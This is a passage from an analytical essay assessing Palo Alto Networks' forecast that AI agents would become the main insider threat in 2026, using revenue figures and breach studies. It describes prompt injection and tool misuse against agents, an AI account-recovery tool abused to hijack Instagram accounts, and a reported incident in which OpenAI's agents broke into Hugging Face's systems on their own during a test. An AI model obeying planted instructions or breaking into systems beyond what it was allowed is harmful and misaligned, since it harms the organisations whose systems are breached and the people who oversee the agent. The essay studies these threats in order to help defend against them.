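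Arora explained the purchase on a call with analysts, quoted in Alspach (2026), *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*. He said he could not "intercept and understand somebody else's application" because he did not know how it was supposed to behave. His solution was to train a second AI model alongside the first to supervise it. The problem he described is a real limit on AI firewalls. A filter from an outside vendor can look for known kinds of planted instruction, but it may lack the information needed to determine whether a $480,000 payment is normal for a particular agent. Arora had a reason to stress the problem while defending a $4.5 billion purchase, but his explanation is still hard to reconcile with the edition's confidence in the firewall a year earlier.

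If a supervising model reads the same text as the agent, an attacker can try to fool both. If the same team trained both models on similar data, they may also make similar mistakes.

### What the sales show

The company's most prominent growth figure is Next-Generation Security annual recurring revenue (ARR). Palo Alto Networks (2026) published its latest quarterly results on 18 November 2026, and secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), an automated summary of the filing, lists this ARR at $9.73 billion, up 66% in a year.

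In its June results, Palo Alto Networks (2026) defined the figure as the yearly value of all active contracts, excluding hardware, older subscriptions attached to it, support and professional services. It therefore includes cloud security, security operations and much else that the company sold before AI agents became a concern. The figure is easy to misread as revenue from AI security. A headline in the Chinese financial press, 金融界's *Palo Alto(PANW.US)Q4电话会* (2026), called the previous quarter's figure "AI security ARR" and reported that it had risen 63%.

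The $8.1 billion total at the end of April 2026 also includes $1.6 billion from CyberArk and Chronosphere, which the company acquired. Reported growth was 60%, which implies a total of about $5.1 billion a year earlier. Without the two acquisitions, the total was $6.5 billion and growth was about 28%. An analyst's note summarised in 中财网's *AI安全需求爆发 PANW NGS ARR狂飙60%* (2026) gives the same growth figure.

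For October, growth of 66% to $9.73 billion implies about $5.9 billion a year earlier. Subtracting $1.6 billion again reduces growth to roughly 39%. The true figure is probably lower, because the acquired businesses have likely grown since April and the company has bought others.

Prisma AIRS is a much better measure of demand for AI security, though it also covers models and applications that are not agents. In the June results it had a little over 300 customers, and management expected it to reach $100 million in yearly recurring revenue within a few quarters, Barchart reported. It passed that mark within two quarters. By November 2026 it had more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million in yearly recurring revenue, according to Alspach. Arora called it the fastest-growing product in the company's history.

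Prisma AIRS is growing fast from a small base. It accounts for less than 2% of Next-Generation Security ARR, and only about one in seventy of the company's customers has bought it. If most customers regarded agents as their biggest insider threat, more of them would probably have paid for protection by now, although some may use a competitor's product or rely on tighter permissions.

Sales of identity security are harder to interpret. *Palo Alto Networks says AI agents are driving demand for identity security* (Wang, 2026) appeared in the trade newspaper Digitimes in July 2026. Arora made the same point in November, when Idira's quarterly revenue was up 23%. But the business had already grown 21% over the fiscal year that ended in July, counting CyberArk's revenue as if Palo Alto Networks had owned CyberArk throughout. Agents could have added more than the two-percentage-point difference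 if other demand weakened, but the revenue figures alone don't show whether they did.

Customers also had other reasons to spend. Arora told analysts that suppliers were disclosing critical software flaws at nearly seven times the previous year's monthly average, and the company sells a service that blocks attacks on them until customers can install fixes. MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock gets a fresh AI-fueled boost from earnings* (2026) reported that the company's shares had risen 86% in 2026 by the day of the results. Investors, however, were betting on all of this demand together.

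### Does the seller's interest matter?

The obvious objection is that Palo Alto Networks sells protection against the danger it predicts. Arora told investors on the November call that securing AI agents was an opportunity, and a customer who believes the insider claim is more likely to buy Prisma AIRS. The objection is stronger because the company's mistakes, such as counting machine identities as agents, tended to favour its case, whereas careless mistakes should sometimes make the threat look smaller.

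Palo Alto Networks' financial interest in the claim does not make it false. A company that sincerely expected attacks on agents would also build and buy products to stop them, so the products alone do not show whether the forecast is sincere or a sales pitch. The $25 billion purchase of CyberArk is stronger evidence that management believed in the market for identity security than that it expected a wave of attacks, because the purchase can pay off as long as customers are worried.

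OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, doesn't sell security products, which makes it a good check on the company's claim. It released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first three entries are the hijacking of an agent's goals, the misuse of its tools, and the abuse of its identity and privileges, which are almost the same steps as in the company's argument. The last entry is rogue agents, which OWASP separates from hijacked ones, while the company had blurred the two.

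OWASP isn't completely independent of the industry, since many of the volunteers who write its lists work for security vendors. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is a government agency and doesn't sell security products. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, also from December 2025, it warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection entirely and should design systems to limit the damage. It called language models "inherently confusable" deputies, which makes prompt injection a case of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

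Both bodies support the claim that an attacker can turn an agent against its owner. Neither ranked agents above human insiders or said that only an AI firewall could stop the attacks. OWASP also recommended "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task requires. A company can follow that advice by deploying fewer or simpler agents, which may then need less protection.

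## What happened in 2026

The insider claim was partly right about 2026. Outsiders used an AI support tool at Meta to take over Instagram accounts, and criminals began building tools to attack agents. But Palo Alto Networks had predicted that attackers would stop making people their main target, and there is little sign that they did. These conclusions are provisional because most incident reports published in 2026 describe 2025, and even IBM's, which covers a later period than most, ends in February 2026.

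### The Instagram account takeovers

The clearest case of attackers using a company's own AI system comes from Meta, which owns Instagram. Meta notified the Maine Attorney General of a breach that affected 20,225 people. The breach began on 17 April 2026, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. The newsletter This Week in Security quoted Meta's explanation that attackers had exploited "a vulnerability in an AI-assisted account recovery system" to reset passwords. They could then read an account's direct messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth.

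The total is probably an upper bound. In a letter to the state of Nebraska, Meta described its count of affected users there that way, because the real account owners may have reset some of the passwords themselves.

Whether the tool was a co-opted agent depends on what failed. It was authorized to start password resets, and outsiders got it to start them on their behalf, which fits Palo Alto Networks' idea of tool misuse. But The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* attributes the breach to a bug in the recovery tool, which sent reset links to unverified email addresses. The attackers may not have needed to fool the AI model, since an ordinary web form with the same bug would have worked just as well for them.

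The case is stronger evidence for limiting what agents can do than for using an AI firewall. Asking a support assistant to reset a password is normal, so a filter might not have flagged the request. A tool that sent reset links only to the address already on file would have stopped the attack no matter what the attackers typed.

It also supports the company's point that misuse of a trusted system is hard to notice. The attackers took over an average of up to 460 accounts a day, and Meta needed 44 days to find out.

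### Was there a surge in attacks on agents?

One case can't show the "surge" that Palo Alto Networks forecast. The best available figures come from IBM (2026), whose yearly study of data breaches covered 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that this share rose from 13% to 21% in a year, which is too large an increase to be chance if the previous sample was about the same size.

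This growth is real, but most of it came too early to confirm the forecast. Ten of the study's twelve months were in 2025, and more than eight of the twelve had passed when Palo Alto Networks published its predictions. The category is also much broader than agents because it includes any AI model or application.

Most of these breaches also started in more ordinary ways than the prediction suggested. The most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of the affected organisations lacked proper access controls for AI. Prompt injection incidents cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, but the average cost doesn't show how common they were.

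The forecast has partly come true, and there are signs of more to come. In July 2026, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days. These were demonstrations, not attacks on real companies. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, described criminals developing tools to plant instructions where agents would read them. If criminals were still developing such tools in August, the surge had probably only just begun.

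Palo Alto Networks also expected companies to adopt AI governance tools widely. In IBM's study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, and fewer than half actively secured their machine identities. More than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools after their breach, up 88% from the year before, which implies an earlier share above a quarter. The increase is large, but it measures intentions among organisations that had just suffered a breach. This forecast also came partly true. The small share of Palo Alto Networks' own customers that had bought Prisma AIRS also suggests that adoption was only partial.

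### Did attackers move on from people?

As far as the data shows, the prediction that attackers would "no longer make humans their primary target" did not come true. In Unit 42's 2025 cases, Palo Alto Networks found that phishing accounted for 22% of initial access, the same share as exploiting software flaws. Attackers targeted people at some point in 45% of incidents. In IBM's data, which runs slightly later, phishing was the most common way in for the fourth year running, Underhill (2026) noted in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

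The yearly breach study by the telecoms company Verizon gives a somewhat different ranking. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches in its 2025 data began with a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. But people still contributed to 62% of breaches, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*. Attackers were also finding new ways to deceive people, and fake text messages and phone calls succeeded 40% more often than phishing emails.

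If anything was replacing people as the main target, it was unpatched software. Unit 42 saw this most clearly at the largest enterprises, where software flaws accounted for 26% of initial access and phishing for 17%. It attributed the difference to better email filtering and the difficulty of patching large, complicated networks, not to the many AI agents these companies probably have.

The company's case is stronger if it compares human and machine access in general. Security Management reported on a Sophos survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, published in May 2026, in which 71% of organisations had suffered an identity-related breach within a year. More than 60% of root causes involved weak management of human identities, but nearly as many, more than 56%, involved problems with the access given to external applications. Many of those applications have nothing to do with AI.

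Full figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027. They would have to show a very sharp change within a few months for this part of the prediction to be correct.

### Are agents the "biggest" insider threat?

Nobody appears to have compared agents with human insiders, which would be necessary to show that agents are the "biggest" insider threat. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, surveyed 354 organisations that had experienced insider incidents, and DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) summarises the results. DTEX sells protection against insiders, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, much as Palo Alto Networks does. The organisations averaged 25.4 insider incidents in 2025, of which 13.8 came from negligence. The study's other two categories were malicious insiders and employees whom an attacker had outsmarted, for example by stealing their credentials.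 It had no category for agents, and only 19% of the organisations classed agents as equivalent to human insiders.

Unit 42's list of the attack surfaces in its 2025 cases includes people but not AI agents. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) ranks five breach patterns, none of them specific to agents. The closest to a malicious insider is privilege misuse, which fell from 7% of breaches to 3%.

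A rough estimate is still possible, because Ponemon also conducted IBM's study. If each of the 21% of organisations with a breach of an AI system had one such breach, and it cost $6.07 million, the highest average IBM reported for any attack on AI, the average across all organisations would be about $1.3 million. Human insiders cost the organisations in the DTEX study an average of $19.5 million a year, about fifteen times as much. The two studies measure costs differently and cover mostly 2025, but the gap is large, and many attacks on AI systems don't involve an agent. Agents were therefore very unlikely to have been the biggest insider threat when Palo Alto Networks made its prediction, and the threat from them would have had to grow extraordinarily fast to become the biggest in 2026.

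Future studies will have trouble separating incidents caused by AI agents from those caused by employees. If an employee gives an agent too much access and it leaks a file, a survey may record the incident as negligence. Unit 42 also described a case in which the insider was an employee, but the company's own AI assistant made the attack easier by helping the employee research internal systems, write a script to knock services offline and fix the script's errors.

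### Attacks by agents

The most dramatic AI incidents of 2026 were attacks that criminals carried out with their own agents, so they don't support the claim that AI agents are insider threats. Unit 42 described one at a press briefing on 26 August. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported that an attacker had exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses at one of Unit 42's customers in less than 10 hours. Sam Rubin, who leads Unit 42, estimated that this would have taken at least 10 days before AI.

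A week later, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described what appears to be the same case. The attacker wanted a ransom and said during negotiations that they had used leading AI models. Unit 42 also found technical signs of this, including calls to several models in parallel. The attack needed no previously unknown software flaw and was new mainly in its speed. The agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security.

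The attacker got in through a public programming interface, and the agents later obtained master keys to the victim's cloud AI infrastructure. The victim's AI systems therefore played a part, but nothing in the account suggests that the attacker had to take control of one of the victim's own agents.

In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating what may be a similar case, in which an AI agent had allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data (Townsend, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, 2026). In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Most of that rise also came from attackers using their own tools, and the centre thought good security practice would have prevented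 nearly all the attacks it had seen.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test with no attacker involved. Muncaster (2026) reported that OpenAI attributed the incident to misalignment and called it a "warning shot". The incident showed that a developer's own agents can cause serious harm unprompted, a risk the edition's main argument did not cover.

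### The other five predictions

Only one of the other five predictions has enough published evidence to be judged. The remaining four are rated "cannot be judged", which doesn't mean they failed.

| Prediction | Verdict by early December 2026 | Evidence and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Partly happened | Deepfake impersonation was the most common kind of AI-enabled attack in IBM's July 2026 study. The forecast also needs a case in which one forged command set off a chain of automated actions. |
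| Poisoned data | Cannot be judged | The costliest attacks on AI in IBM's 2026 data were prompt injection and model inversion, which extracts training data. Neither requires an attacker to corrupt that data, but successful poisoning could go unnoticed. |
| Executive liability | Cannot be judged | The Spanish investigation that Townsend reported in September 2026 is a regulator's inquiry into a breach. The forecast requires a major lawsuit against an executive personally. |
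| Quantum-safe encryption | Cannot be judged | Only 34% of organisations in IBM's July 2026 study could see which encryption they used. This supports the company's view that migration will be hard, but the forecast was about government mandates and a quantum milestone. |
| The browser as workplace | Cannot be judged | The attack on a browser agent that Constantin reported in July 2026 shows why controls might be needed. Adoption figures would show whether organisations installed them. |

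The impersonation forecast got the direction right. A quarter of malicious breaches in IBM's study involved AI, up 56% in a year. Malicious breaches were 55% of the total, so AI-enabled attacks made up about 14% of all breaches.

The browser forecast addresses a real problem. Browser activity played a role in 48% of Unit 42's cases in 2025, up from 44% in 2024. Verizon found that the share of employees who often used AI tools rose from 15% to 45% in a year. In its summary, Verizon describes all 45% as users of unapproved tools, but its detailed finding covers frequent use of AI tools in general, so the figure may overstate how many employees broke the rules.

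### The "Year of the Defender"

Palo Alto Networks had predicted that defenders would "finally and decisively pull ahead" in 2026. In August its own threat intelligence group, Unit 42, warned that AI had instead shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers, and Rubin said organisations were "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly".

Unit 42 has a commercial interest in this warning too, because it sells a service called Frontier AI Defense, and customers who believe that attackers are ahead have a reason to buy it. But a company has little to gain from contradicting its own forecast within a year, so the warning deserves more weight than another optimistic forecast would.

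Other security vendors agreed that defenders had not won yet. In Alspach's *Illumio CEO* (2026), published on 30 November, Andrew Rubin of Illumio said that defences had not kept up with the likely pace of attacks and predicted a "very, very bumpy ride" in 2027. In a more hopeful interview with the same outlet, Galina Antova of Kai thought AI could give defenders a permanent advantage within 18 months, though even that would put the turning point after 2026.

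The company's best reply is that its forecast was about defenders armed with "unified, AI-native platforms". Palo Alto Networks wrote in the press release that AI-driven defences would give defenders the advantage and shorten response times. Many organisations did not have such defences. In IBM's study, half of the organisations used AI agents to hunt for threats and respond to attacks, but only 18% used agents to find and manage vulnerabilities.

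IBM's figures give this reply some support. Breaches at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security cost $1.93 million less and ended 65 days sooner than breaches at organisations that didn't use them. The benefit could be larger, because a study of breaches leaves out attacks that defences stopped completely. But companies that can afford extensive AI may also have more staff and better backups, which would shorten their breaches anyway.

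The bigger problem is that these figures compare defenders with each other, so they don't show whether defenders are pulling ahead of attackers. The average breach in IBM's study took 247 days to identify and contain, which reversed several years of gradual improvement. If organisations without security AI took at least that long, heavy users of it still needed about 182 days or more. The DTEX study found that insider incidents took 67 days to contain in 2025, down from 86 in 2023, but that improvement also came before the "Year of the Defender" began.

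A good test of the reply would follow similar companies with and without AI-driven defence through 2025 and 2026, counting both the attacks they stopped and the breaches they suffered. If the companies with AI-driven defence had fewer and shorter breaches in 2026 than in 2025, the forecast would be right about them. If they only did better than the other companies, without improving on 2025, the forecast would be wrong even on Palo Alto Networks' narrower reading. It would also help to know whether the customer in Unit 42's 10-hour case was already using AI-driven defences.

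The forecast did not come true for defenders as a whole, but it may have been meant only for certain companies, and it cannot be judged for them yet. The edition's two suggested proofs, a major attack stopped within minutes and cheaper insurance, cannot be judged yet either.

### The edition for 2027

Palo Alto Networks does not appear to have published its predictions for 2027 by early December 2026, although the previous edition came out on 18 November 2025. Google (2026) released its security forecast for 2027 on 11 November. In its last edition, Palo Alto Networks declared the predictions from the year before "proven true". If it says the same of the "Year of the Defender" in the next one, it will have to reconcile that with what Unit 42 said in August.
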